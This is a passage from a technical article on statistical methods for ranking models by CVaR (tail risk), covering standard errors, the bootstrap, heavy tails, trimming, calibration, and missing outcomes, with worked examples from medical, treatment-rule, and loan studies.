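H has a CVaR of 5.0 and J has 4.0. The differences average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the standard error is 0.66 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.3. J looks better, but the interval includes zero, so this test set is not enough to rank the two models.

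Ignoring the pairing would have given a standard error of 2.6, and matching the paired precision would then take about 15 times as many cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing for average scores, because even unrelated language models tend to do poorly on the same questions. For CVaR, agreement on ordinary cases doesn't help. If H and J had shared none of their five worst cases, pairing would not have reduced the standard error.

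When a model's answers vary at random, evaluators often ask each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging over these answers, combined with pairing, can greatly reduce the smallest detectable difference between two models. For CVaR over single answers, the evaluator should average the scores Zᵢ rather than the losses, because averaging the losses first would hide occasional bad answers. The evaluator should then compute the standard error by treating each question, with all its answers, as one unit.

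The paired standard error also has a weakness, since only five cases in the example have a nonzero difference. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. That warning concerns ordinary evaluation scores, but CVaR uses only the tail, and at α = 0.05 a test set needs several thousand cases before its tail contains a few hundred.

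Ranking models by CVaR is harder than ranking them by average loss, and how much harder depends on the shape of the tail. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) calculates that for smooth, light-tailed losses, the standard error of CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.47 times that of the mean, so detecting a gap of the same size takes about six times as many cases with CVaR as with the mean. For the exponential losses discussed earlier, it takes 39 times as many.

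Pairing also doesn't remove the downward bias of the plug-in estimate unless the bias is the same for both models. Pitera and Schmidt (2022) found in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails* that standard estimates understate risk most when tails are heavy and samples are small. A small test set may therefore favor the model with the heavier tail, even though CVaR is supposed to penalize that model.

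### What the bootstrap adds

The bootstrap avoids the normal approximation. The evaluator draws 100 cases at random with replacement, keeping each case's two losses together, then recomputes both thresholds and the difference between the two CVaRs. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. This interval can be lopsided, as the sampling error often is, and it accounts for error in the thresholds.

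Bootstrap resampling cannot produce a loss worse than the worst one observed. With 20 cases and α = 0.05, the CVaR estimate is the largest loss, and about 64% of resamples include that loss and so give the same estimate. The bootstrap therefore gives little information about how different another test set could be. If the losses have infinite variance, the ordinary bootstrap can give wrong intervals even in large samples.

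Another mistake is to choose a model and measure its advantage on the same resampled data. Cotet and Krawczuk (2025), in *Why risk matters for protein binder design*, simulated searches for proteins that bind to a target, running each method 20 times. They compared choosing a method by its average result with choosing it by CVaR at α = 0.1, which averages only two runs. Choosing by CVaR appeared to save up to $16,000 per search when they chose and evaluated on the same resampled runs, but they found no significant saving when they chose on 16 runs and evaluated on the other four.

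### Fixing α before looking at the results

The ranking of two models can reverse as α changes. An evaluator who tries several values and reports the one with the clearest gap will find differences "significant at the 5% level" between equally good models more than 5% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose α before comparing the models, for example from the largest shift expected in use.

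*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how to check a comparison method by running all of it on two samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is then zero, so if 95% intervals exclude zero much more often than one time in 20, they are too narrow. The paper also cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

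The models can also be compared at every α. If one is at least as good as the other by CVaR at every α, economists say it has second-order stochastic dominance over the other. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, developed a test that allows some exceptions to this condition. They multiply each CVaR by its α, square the gap between the two models, and add up the squares over all α. The result depends on what share of this total comes from values of α at which the supposedly better model is worse.

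This test avoids choosing one α but gives the far tail little weight. A gap of 1 in CVaR at α = 0.05 counts 1/400 as much as a gap of 1 in the average. The theory also assumes bounded losses without ties. The variance formula treats the two models' samples as independent, so the test does not benefit from pairing. A simpler option is to report the gap at every tail size, from one case to the whole test set, as *Rank-size analysis of optimal portfolio weights with a reverse-engineering application* (2026) does for investment portfolios. Readers can then see where the ranking changes.

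Comparing many models creates a similar problem, because the apparent winner may have been lucky. For bounded losses, Mansouri shows that the sampling error when choosing among M models is of order √(ln(2M)/(αn)) times the maximum loss. Comparing 100 models instead of two takes about four times as many cases for the same guarantee. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) gives a method for finding the option with the lowest CVaR when the evaluator can collect more data during the comparison. As the allowed chance of a wrong choice approaches zero, the average number of samples the method needs approaches the theoretical minimum, even with heavy-tailed losses.

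### When losses have heavy tails

The paired standard error requires a finite variance. Mulumudi and colleagues make only the assumption behind their limit for distribution shift, that the average of L^(1+λ) is at most M for some λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ allows heavier tails. For example, if the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−1.6), λ can be any value below 0.6.

Under this assumption, the error in CVaR is of order

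(1/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × n^(−λ/(1+λ)).

| λ | Error shrinks in proportion to | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |

At λ = 1 the variance is finite and the error shrinks at the usual rate, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. At λ = 0.5 it takes 1,000 times as much. Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on the error, so no method can improve on the rate for every distribution that meets the assumption.

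When only a fraction α of cases have large losses, the formula, despite its factor of 1/α, gives the same error of order B/√(αn) as stated earlier for losses between 0 and B. This is because M is then about αB² at λ = 1.

The paper's bound for the plug-in estimate needs caution. It widens only slowly as the required confidence rises, but the paper takes this from "known results" and does not derive it. For ordinary averages of heavy-tailed data with only a finite variance, reducing the allowed chance of failure from 5% to 0.05% can widen the bound almost tenfold, whereas the paper's formula widens it by half.

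### How one observation can reverse the choice

Mulumudi and colleagues also construct two models, here called U and V, whose ranking can depend on a single test case. Both have zero loss on slightly more than 1 − α of cases. On the rest, U has a heavy-tailed loss z. If z falls between n and 2n, where n is the size of the test set, V's loss is far lower than U's. Otherwise, V's loss is higher by a small fixed amount.

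A single test case can change which of two models, U and V, has the lower estimated CVaR. Suppose α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, so the estimate averages the 100 largest losses. Both models have zero loss on 92% of cases. On the other 8%, V's loss is 1 higher than U's, except when z is between 1,000 and 2,000, where V's loss is 499 lower. These exceptions are so rare that U's true CVaR is lower by 0.8. But if a test set has 80 cases with nonzero losses and one of them is an exception, V's total loss is lower by 499 − 79 = 420, so its estimated CVaR is lower by 420/100 = 4.2. If a zero-loss case replaces that exception, U's estimated CVaR is lower by 0.79.

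The probability of drawing such a test set is of order n^(−λ)/(ln n)². With λ = 0.5 and the numbers above, it is about one in 27,000. The construction therefore shows that reversals are possible under the moment assumption alone, but not that they are common. It also needs a different V for each n, because the range where V does better moves outward as the test set grows.

In the example from Mulumudi and colleagues, so many losses are zero that CVaR is again the average loss divided by α. Ranking by average loss therefore reverses on the same test sets, so the example does not support their claim that this instability is a difference between CVaR and average loss.

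Reversals are much more likely when a serious failure is about as rare as one case per test set. Suppose model R has a loss of 1 on every case, while model S has a loss of 0 on 99% of cases and 10 on the other 1%. At α = 0.05, R has a CVaR of 1 and S has 2, so R is better. In a test set of 100 cases:

- About 37% of the time, S has no failures, and the evaluator wrongly prefers S.
- Another 37% of the time, S has exactly one failure. The evaluator correctly prefers R, but only because of that record.

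If the loss has a known maximum B, replacing one record can change each model's CVaR by at most B/(αn), so it cannot reverse a gap larger than 2B/(αn). For R and S, replacing one record cannot reverse an observed gap of 1 once the test set has more than 400 cases.

### Truncation and median-of-means

Truncation replaces every value above a cutoff B with B. Mulumudi and colleagues show that this lowers the average by at most M/B^λ and keeps the variance below M × B^(1−λ). At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the cutoff halves the bias bound and doubles the variance bound. They raise the cutoff as the test set grows so that the bias approaches zero. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) measured this trade-off in simulations with 4,096 cases each. A very low cutoff increased the typical error but produced fewer extremely bad estimates.

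To guard against corrupted records as well, Mulumudi and colleagues combine truncation with median-of-means:

1. Shuffle the test cases and divide them into equal blocks.
2. For a candidate threshold t, compute the CVaR formula in each block, using truncated losses.
3. Take the median of the block results.
4. Repeat for other values of t, and keep the lowest median.

A few corrupted records can spoil only a few blocks, so the median stays close to the results from the uncorrupted blocks. The guarantee assumes that M and λ are known well enough to set the cutoff, and that whoever corrupted the records did not know how the shuffle would divide them into blocks.

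The guarantee also requires a lot of data. At 95% confidence, the main proof uses more than 140 blocks. With 1,000 test cases, each block would have about seven cases and, on average, less than one tail case at α = 0.05. An evaluator can use fewer blocks, but then the guarantee does not apply.

The median can also hide rare failures as well as corrupted records. If the evaluator divides 1,000 cases for model S into 20 blocks of 50, about 60% of the blocks will contain no failures. The median will then usually be zero, and S will appear better than R. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2024) presents another estimator that tolerates a small share of altered data and achieves the best possible accuracy at every sample size under minimal assumptions.

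### Extreme-value models

Extreme-value methods use moderately large losses to estimate the effect of larger ones. Above a high enough threshold u, the excess losses of most common continuous distributions approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, with a larger ξ meaning a heavier tail. If a share p of losses exceeds u, and p is larger than α, then

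CVaR_α ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × (1 + ((p/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 losses exceed u = 2, and the fitted values are σ = 1 and ξ = 0.5. At α = 0.01, the estimated CVaR is 12.6. This estimate uses 100 losses, whereas the plug-in estimate would average only ten. But the standard error of ξ is about 0.15, and lowering or raising ξ by that much, with σ unchanged, gives a CVaR of 9.0 or 20.1. Errors in σ partly offset this, but the ranking of two models can still depend on a small difference in their fitted values of ξ.

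A low threshold u includes losses that don't follow the Pareto pattern, which biases the estimate, while a high one leaves few losses to fit. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) estimates this bias and subtracts it. The method assumes independent, continuous losses with ξ between 0 and 1, and a tail that approaches the Pareto pattern in a regular way. These assumptions exclude right-or-wrong scores and losses with a fixed maximum.

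The corrected extreme-value method was tested at α = 0.002 on samples of 5,000 to 50,000. Its typical error was lower than that of the plug-in estimate and the uncorrected extreme-value method, except in a few comparisons at the smallest sample size. In most tests, its 95% intervals contained the true CVaR about 95% of the time, but for one distribution they did so only 73% of the time, even with samples of 50,000. These results support the method for very small α and large samples, but they don't show how it performs on a few hundred test cases.

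In *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019), an earlier version of the approach helped choose among five options when α was very small, but only for some distributions. Unlike trimming, extrapolation keeps the large losses, so a corrupted record can distort ξ and, through it, the whole estimated tail.

### Interval CVaR

Interval CVaR leaves out the worst share β of losses and averages the rest of the tail:

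Interval CVaR = (α × CVaR_α − β × CVaR_β)/(α − β).

With β = 0.01 and α = 0.05, it leaves out the worst 1% of losses and averages the rest of the worst 5%. This drops each model's largest loss and gives 4.0 for H and 3.25 for J. J still ranks first, and mistakenly recording H's loss of 9 as 900 would not change either average.

You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, prove that trimming the largest losses is necessary and sufficient for qualitative robustness when fitting regression models, under conditions on the model and loss. An estimator is qualitatively robust if a small change in the data distribution can cause only a small change in the estimate. They cite an earlier result that the interval CVaR of a sample has a similar property only if both ends of the distribution are trimmed.

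The test's measure of distance counts a change as small if it moves only a tiny share of cases, however far it moves them. Giving a model a disastrous loss on one case in a million is therefore a small change, so any measure that responds to that loss fails the test. Training on average loss also fails it.

### The dispute over trimming

The argument for trimming is that one record that may be wrong should not decide which model is chosen. *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) argues that valid empirical results should not depend much on a few outliers, and offers a test of whether removing them significantly changes an estimate. CVaR at α = 0.05 on 100 cases can rarely meet this standard because it averages only the five largest losses.

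The argument against trimming is that the few extreme cases may be the reason for using CVaR. Dropping the worst 1% of losses gives an interval CVaR of 0 for S and 1 for R, which reverses the correct ranking. More test data would make the wrong ranking more stable. Trimming also removes the guarantee about distribution shift, because interval CVaR ignores the cases that would do the most damage if they became more common.

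Trimming can also lead developers to choose the wrong model when they select by a trimmed measure. In *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) found that minimizing CVaR generally leads to robust choices and minimizing VaR generally does not. VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its threshold, so minimizing it can favor options that concentrate their losses there. Interval CVaR also leaves out the largest losses, so using it to pick the best of many models carries a similar risk.

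Zhai and colleagues, in their work on outliers, give a construction that shows why the losses alone cannot determine which model is better. R and S are an example of it. If S's losses of 10 are real, S has a CVaR of 2 and R is better. If they come from corrupted records, S's true loss is always 0 and S is better. The observed losses are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only those losses must choose the wrong model in one case.

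Losing that guarantee makes the case against trimming stronger than the case for it when judging models under distribution shift. Trimming is still useful as a check. If the ranking is the same with and without the worst 1%, corrupted records in that 1% probably don't affect which model ranks higher. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report both rankings and the CVaR of the removed part, then examine the records responsible.

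### Telling a corrupted record from a true failure

Evidence that a record is wrong should come from the original source, such as the patient's chart or the sensor log, and not from the size of the loss. A patient weight of 7,000 kilograms is an entry error whichever model's loss it raises. If the label could be wrong, someone who has not seen the models' predictions should label the case again.

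The evaluator can also rerun the model on the case and test it on new cases like it. If a driving model misjudges one foggy junction, the evaluator should test it on other foggy junctions. Repeated failures on correctly recorded cases show that the problem is in the model. A single success doesn't rule out a problem with the model, since the failure may be intermittent.

Comparing models' answers gives weaker evidence about whether a label is correct than checking the source. When every model confidently gives the same answer and it differs from the label, a wrong label is a likely explanation, but the models may also be making the same mistake. The label is more likely to be right when only one model fails, though it still has to be checked against the source.

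The evaluator should set the rules for removing records before seeing which model benefits, and remove a bad record for both models. Interval CVaR can remove different records for each model, because it drops each model's own worst cases. Checking only large losses would bias the comparison, since a wrong label can hide a failure by matching a wrong prediction. The evaluator should therefore check a random sample of low-loss cases in the same way. For H and J, checking the high-loss records takes little work, because only six have a loss above 1.

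## What experiments comparing models by mean and by CVaR have found

Ranking models by CVaR is worth the extra data only if the ranking sometimes differs from the one by average loss and still holds when the data change. The satellite-image experiment gave limited evidence that it does both. Experiments on treatment rules, medical images and loans provide more evidence, but in some of them a model that treats every case alike has a better CVaR than trained models.

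### Treatment rules trained on 200 patients

A treatment rule recommends one of two treatments based on a patient's characteristics. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of learning such a rule. An existing method trains the rule directly to optimize CVaR. The paper's own method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment for patients with given characteristics, then recommends the treatment whose distribution has the better CVaR.

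Each simulated trial had 200 patients, with 20 characteristics per patient, and the simulation ran 100 times for each of two shifts. In the covariate shift, only the training patients had extreme values among their characteristics. In the outcome shift, only the training outcomes contained extreme noise. Higher outcomes are better, so CVaR here is the average outcome among the worst-off patients, and a higher CVaR is also better. The table gives the results for three rules trained directly for CVaR.

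| Shift | Tail fraction used in training | Mean outcome | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0.1 | 2.092 | −1.695 | −0.656 | 0.360 |
| | 0.25 | 2.145 | −1.605 | −0.573 | 0.431 |
| | 0.5 | 2.174 | −1.547 | −0.528 | 0.471 |
| Outcome | 0.1 | 1.430 | −1.349 | −0.594 | 0.169 |
| | 0.25 | 1.463 | −1.300 | −0.550 | 0.209 |
| | 0.5 | 1.504 | −1.250 | −0.497 | 0.259 |

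These rules rank in the same order by the mean and by all three CVaRs. The rule trained on the worst 10% of outcomes did worst even on the worst 10% of test outcomes. One likely reason is that this rule had the least information to learn from, since 10% of 200 patients is only 20.

The criteria were very unlikely to disagree in this simulation because the noise in a patient's outcome was the same under both treatments. The treatment with the better mean therefore also had the better CVaR at every α, and a rule that chose the wrong treatment less often tended to do better by every measure.

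The rule based on whole distributions did much better at α = 0.25. Its CVaR was −0.323 under the covariate shift and −0.114 under the outcome shift, compared with −0.142 and −0.016 for the best possible rule. Its results also varied about a third as much between repetitions as those of the rule trained for CVaR at the same α. Fang and colleagues suggest that it was more robust because it depends more directly on the distribution of outcomes than on a single training objective.

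That advantage did not carry over to a simpler simulation of 1,000 patients with 10 characteristics each and no shift. The same kind of rule had a CVaR of −0.144 at α = 0.25, compared with −0.060 for the rule trained directly. The first rule estimates distributions by averaging over similar patients, which Fang and colleagues found works poorly when patients have many characteristics. They recommend a version based on random forests, which scored −0.062 in that simulation.

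### Where the mean and CVaR disagreed

Fang and colleagues also analyzed a real trial of HIV treatments with 1,046 participants. The outcome was the change in a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. They fitted one random-forest model of the outcome distributions and derived three rules from it, each with a different target. One rule targeted a score from cumulative prospect theory, which weights losses more than equal gains.

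| Target of the rule | Mean outcome | CVaR at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.0 | −108.8 |
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | 45.0 | −105.4 |
| Prospect-theory score | 53.6 | −104.6 |

Of the six rules in the study, the one that targeted the mean ranked first by mean and fifth by CVaR. The one that targeted CVaR ranked last by mean and second by CVaR, behind the prospect-theory rule. The prospect-theory rule could outrank it because the CVaR rule targets the worst outcomes for each type of patient separately, while the evaluation is based on the worst outcomes among all patients together.

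The differences in CVaR are small compared with the noise. Each test set had about 209 patients, so the worst quarter contained about 52. The largest gap in CVaR between any two of the six rules was 5.3, while the CVaR of a single rule varied between random splits of the data with a standard deviation of 17 to 22. The trial shows that the mean and CVaR can rank rules differently on real patients, but because it involved no shift, it doesn't show which would have been the better guide to later patients.

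### Medical images under increasing corruption

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, tested rankings under a controlled shift. They trained a network to classify tissue in PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of the bowel, and tested it on the original test images and on versions with five increasing levels of corruption. They computed the mean loss and the CVaR at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The test set has 7,180 images, so these tails contain about 72, 359 and 1,436 images.

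For each image, their method first finds all the class probabilities that are consistent with the labels of similar training images. This collection, called a credal set, is small when there are many similar images and large when there are few. For example, if all the similar images have the same label and the plausibility level is 0.95, a combined similarity weight of 10 limits the other labels to a probability of at most 0.5%, while a weight of 0.1 allows up to 40%. The method then makes the prediction whose losses above a threshold are smallest in the worst case over the set.

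The comparison included SQwash and Curi and colleagues' AdaCVaR, two methods that train for CVaR. The credal method matched or beat both on CVaR at all three values of α and across the corruption levels. Its mean loss was slightly worse than theirs under light corruption and better under heavy corruption.

This is the result most favorable to CVaR in these experiments. On nearly clean images, the mean and CVaR ranked the methods differently, and the CVaR ranking matched the ranking by mean loss after a large shift. But the credal method was designed to become less confident on unfamiliar images, and the corruptions made the images unfamiliar. The result therefore doesn't show that a low CVaR would predict robustness for models built in other ways.

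A forecast that gives all nine tissue types the same probability is a useful baseline. Its logistic loss (log loss) is 2.20 on every image at every level of corruption, so its CVaR is also 2.20 at every α. A trained model has a higher loss than this on any image where it gives the correct class a probability below 11%, so its CVaR at α = 0.01 can easily exceed 2.20 even if it classifies most images correctly. The credal method approaches the uniform forecast as the plausibility level approaches zero, because every set of probabilities then counts as plausible.

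Löhr and colleagues also ran a driving simulation that shows how CVaR can fail when the data contain no disasters. A short route through three hazardous cells was better on average than a safe detour, but about 27% of drives along it ended in a crash. An agent that minimized CVaR using estimated crash rates took the short route as long as it had no recorded crashes, because it then estimated the crash rate as zero. An agent that used credal sets always took the detour.

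### Twenty comparisons on loan data

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives the clearest example of models whose ranking by mean loss reverses when they are ranked by CVaR. It uses 53,367 LendingClub loans with known repayment outcomes. A boosted decision tree model forecasts the probability that a borrower will default. Its loss is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment).

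Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes and compared policies for choosing which to recover. One policy chose the outcomes that would most reduce uncertainty about the model's CVaR, and another chose at random. Each policy recovered about 16% of the hidden training outcomes in eight batches, and Mansouri refitted the model after every batch. Mansouri repeated this 20 times, hiding different outcomes each time.

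In all 20 runs, the targeted policy led to a lower CVaR at α = 0.05, and the random policy led to a lower mean loss. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. Each test set had about 10,670 loans, with about 534 in the tail, far more than in the HIV trial. However, all 20 runs drew on the same loans, so they do not show that the pattern would appear at another lender, and none tested the models on later borrowers.

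The next table adds two forecasts that are the same for every borrower. Mansouri includes the 50% forecast. The other, 16.2%, is the share of these loans that ended in default, and its losses can be calculated directly from that share.

| Forecast | Mean loss | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with targeted labels | 0.1362 | 0.854 |
| Model with random labels | 0.1347 | 0.868 |
| 16.2% for every loan | 0.136 | 0.702 |
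| 50% for every loan | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both constant forecasts have a much lower CVaR than either model. The forecast of 16.2% also has about the same mean loss as the models, so the models had learned little that improved their average loss. An evaluator who compared only the 0.854 and 0.868 in the first two rows could miss this.

### Why a constant forecast can have the lowest CVaR

A forecast of 50% has the lowest CVaR in the table, even though it can't help a lender decide whom to lend to. The objection to CVaR is that it can rank cautious, uninformative forecasts above ones that are exactly right.

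Suppose half of borrowers have a 10% risk of default and the other half have a 30% risk. The table compares a forecaster who knows these risks with two constant forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean loss | CVaR over single borrowers, α = 0.05 | CVaR over the two groups, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 30%, as appropriate | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 20% for everyone | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

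CVaR over single borrowers reverses the ranking by mean loss. The tail of the correct forecast consists of low-risk borrowers who defaulted, who make up exactly 5% of all borrowers and each have a loss of 0.9² = 0.81. Their forecasts of 10% were correct, because one in ten such borrowers will default. Any forecaster who correctly identifies low-risk people will have some losses like this, which a forecaster can avoid by never calling anyone low-risk.

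Averaging within groups before taking the tail removes this effect (last column). If the mix of borrowers changes but the risk within each group stays the same, the correct forecast remains the best of the three, with an average loss of at most 0.21. The constant forecast of 50% is better only if the risks within groups change a lot. For example, if half of all supposedly low-risk borrowers began to default, the average loss on that group would be 0.41 with the old forecast of 10% and 0.25 with the forecast of 50%. Whether the more cautious forecast is preferable therefore depends on which kind of shift the evaluator expects.

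The same thing happened in one of the simulations by Fang and colleagues, with 1,000 patients and 300 characteristics. In all 100 repetitions, the random-forest rule that targeted CVaR at α = 0.1 gave every patient the same treatment. Its CVaR was −0.858, better than the −1.185 to −1.040 of the three rules trained directly for CVaR. Its mean outcome, calculated from the formula that generated the data, was about 1.09, worse than their 1.25 to 1.31. The treatment mainly harms patients who would otherwise have had very good outcomes, which lowers the mean but adds little to the lower tail. A method that modeled only the mean had a better CVaR than any of these four rules, at −0.717.

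### The cost to calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. Training for average loss encourages calibration when the loss is strictly proper, meaning reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. Log loss and Brier loss have this property.

Löhr and colleagues proved that CVaR generally removes this incentive. Once the threshold is fixed, only the part of a loss above it counts. Under regularity conditions, the true probabilities are no longer the best forecast if forecasting them would give a loss above the threshold for some outcomes but not for others.

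In one example, two classes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and only log loss above a threshold of 0.5 counts. Under the true forecast, the likely class has a loss of 0.22. The forecaster can therefore lower that class's probability to 0.61, where its loss reaches 0.5, without penalty. This raises the unlikely class's probability to 0.39 and reduces its loss from 1.61 to 0.93. The average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and the forecast is no longer calibrated.

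Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, reached a similar conclusion by splitting CVaR into parts. Their starting point, written with α as the tail fraction, is

CVaR_α = average loss + (1 − α) × (average loss in the tail − average loss outside it).

For a proper loss, the average loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error measures how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the forecast is known. Verma and colleagues split each of the three averages this way. Calibration error outside the tail then appears with a minus sign, and they conclude that using CVaR improves calibration in the tail but worsens it elsewhere.

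The conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The first term includes the loss outside the tail with a weight of 1 − α, which exactly cancels the subtracted term. Errors outside the tail therefore have no effect on CVaR, so training for CVaR doesn't reward them. Such training may make a model less calibrated outside the tail, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

The split of loss into calibration error and refinement error also doesn't always hold inside the tail, because whether a case is in the tail depends on its outcome. Suppose a model gives everyone a 10% risk of an illness that 20% of people develop. At α = 0.2, the tail consists of the people who became ill. Their Brier loss is 0.81, but their calibration error of 0.01 and refinement error of 0.64 add up to only 0.65. The proof by Löhr and colleagues doesn't use this split, so it better supports the claim that CVaR can reduce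 calibration.

A simulation by Verma and colleagues did not show the trade-off. They trained two logistic regressions on data about a disease that affected 20% of people, one for average loss and one for CVaR over the worst 70% of cases. Training for CVaR reduced calibration error from 6.44% to 3.67% over the whole population, and from 21.08% to 7.53% among people with the disease. The second comparison is hard to interpret, because even the true probabilities would look badly calibrated in a group where everyone is ill. A tail of 70% is also close to the whole distribution, so the simulation is weak evidence about what happens at α = 0.05.

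### Reporting both measures with a baseline

Evaluators can still use CVaR despite the constant-forecast objection. Mansouri responds to the objection by showing the constant forecast next to the models, with both mean loss and CVaR. Readers can then see that always forecasting 50% gives a low CVaR but a high mean loss.

Models may need to be compared with more than one baseline. Among constant forecasts, the overall rate of the event has the lowest mean Brier loss, while 50% has the lowest CVaR whenever both outcomes have frequencies above α. On the loan data, only comparison with the overall rate shows that the models' mean losses were no better than a constant forecast's. For a problem with several classes, the corresponding baselines are the class frequencies and equal probabilities. For treatment rules, they are giving everyone the first treatment and giving everyone the second.

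If a model has a lower mean loss than the baselines but a higher CVaR, the evaluator should look at the cases in its tail. In the example with two groups of borrowers, those cases were unlucky outcomes of correct forecasts. When that happens, CVaR over groups is the better measure. If the tail contains a type of case on which the model is systematically wrong, the high CVaR reflects a real weakness.

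### When some outcomes are missing

All these comparisons assume that the evaluator knows the outcome of every test case, but past decisions often determine which outcomes are available. A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay but never learns whether rejected applicants would have, and the model's largest errors may be among the rejected applicants.

Mansouri gives an example in which outcomes are known for 25% of cases, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and α = 0.5. If every missing outcome is 0, the first model has a CVaR of 0.25 and the second has a CVaR of 1. If every missing outcome is 1, the values are swapped. The observed data are identical in both situations, so we couldn't tell which model is better even with more data of the same kind.

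The evaluator has to assume a limit on how much the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones, which Mansouri expresses as a number Γ. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of the event may differ between observed and missing cases by at most a factor of Γ. For example, if 10% of accepted applicants of some type defaulted, Γ = 2 allows a default rate between 5.3% and 18.2% for rejected applicants of that type. Γ = 1 means the two rates are the same.

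The limits on CVaR then follow in three steps:

1. For each missing case, compute the model's loss under both possible outcomes.
2. For the upper limit, give the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows. For the lower limit, give it the lowest.
3. Apply the minimum formula for CVaR to the observed and missing cases together.

The assignment in the second step is the most extreme one at every threshold, so the evaluator needs to make it only once. Mansouri proved that every value between the two limits is consistent with the data and the assumption, so the evaluator can narrow the interval only by collecting more outcomes or making a stronger assumption. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

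Mansouri tested this by hiding known outcomes in a way that matched Γ = 3 and comparing three models in pairs. At α = 0.05, the intervals ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. At α = 0.1, they left all 60 undecided. A rough calculation suggests the results differed because, even under the most favorable assumption that Γ = 3 allows, defaults would make up only about 6% of the loans, enough to fill a 5% tail but not a 10% one. When Mansouri assumed Γ = 1, the analysis ranked all 120 pairs and got 16 wrong.

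Missing outcomes also changed a ranking by CVaR on real loan applications. Mansouri compared three models on the accepted loans from 2012, then estimated each model's CVaR for all 390,644 people who applied that year.

| Model | Accepted loans | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703 to 0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770 to 0.831 |
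| Logistic regression, defaults counted twice | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782 to 0.833 |

The last model had the lowest CVaR on accepted loans and the highest on all applicants at Γ = 1. The tail contained about 2,670 accepted loans, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the reversal. The shift to all applicants adds cases that the test data lack, since 180,903 applicants had credit scores below the minimum for a loan and none received one. The estimates for these people come from a model fitted to accepted borrowers, so the figures for all applicants are much less certain than those for accepted loans.

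To decide which missing outcomes an evaluator should recover first, Mansouri gives each missing case a priority score. The score is the width of the range of probabilities that Γ allows, multiplied by the difference the outcome would make to the loss above the threshold, then divided by α and by the cost of finding out the outcome. With one model and a fixed threshold, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about CVaR, compared with 16% for a random choice. Choosing the cases where the model was least certain removed almost none, because a forecast near 50% has nearly the same Brier loss whichever outcome occurs.
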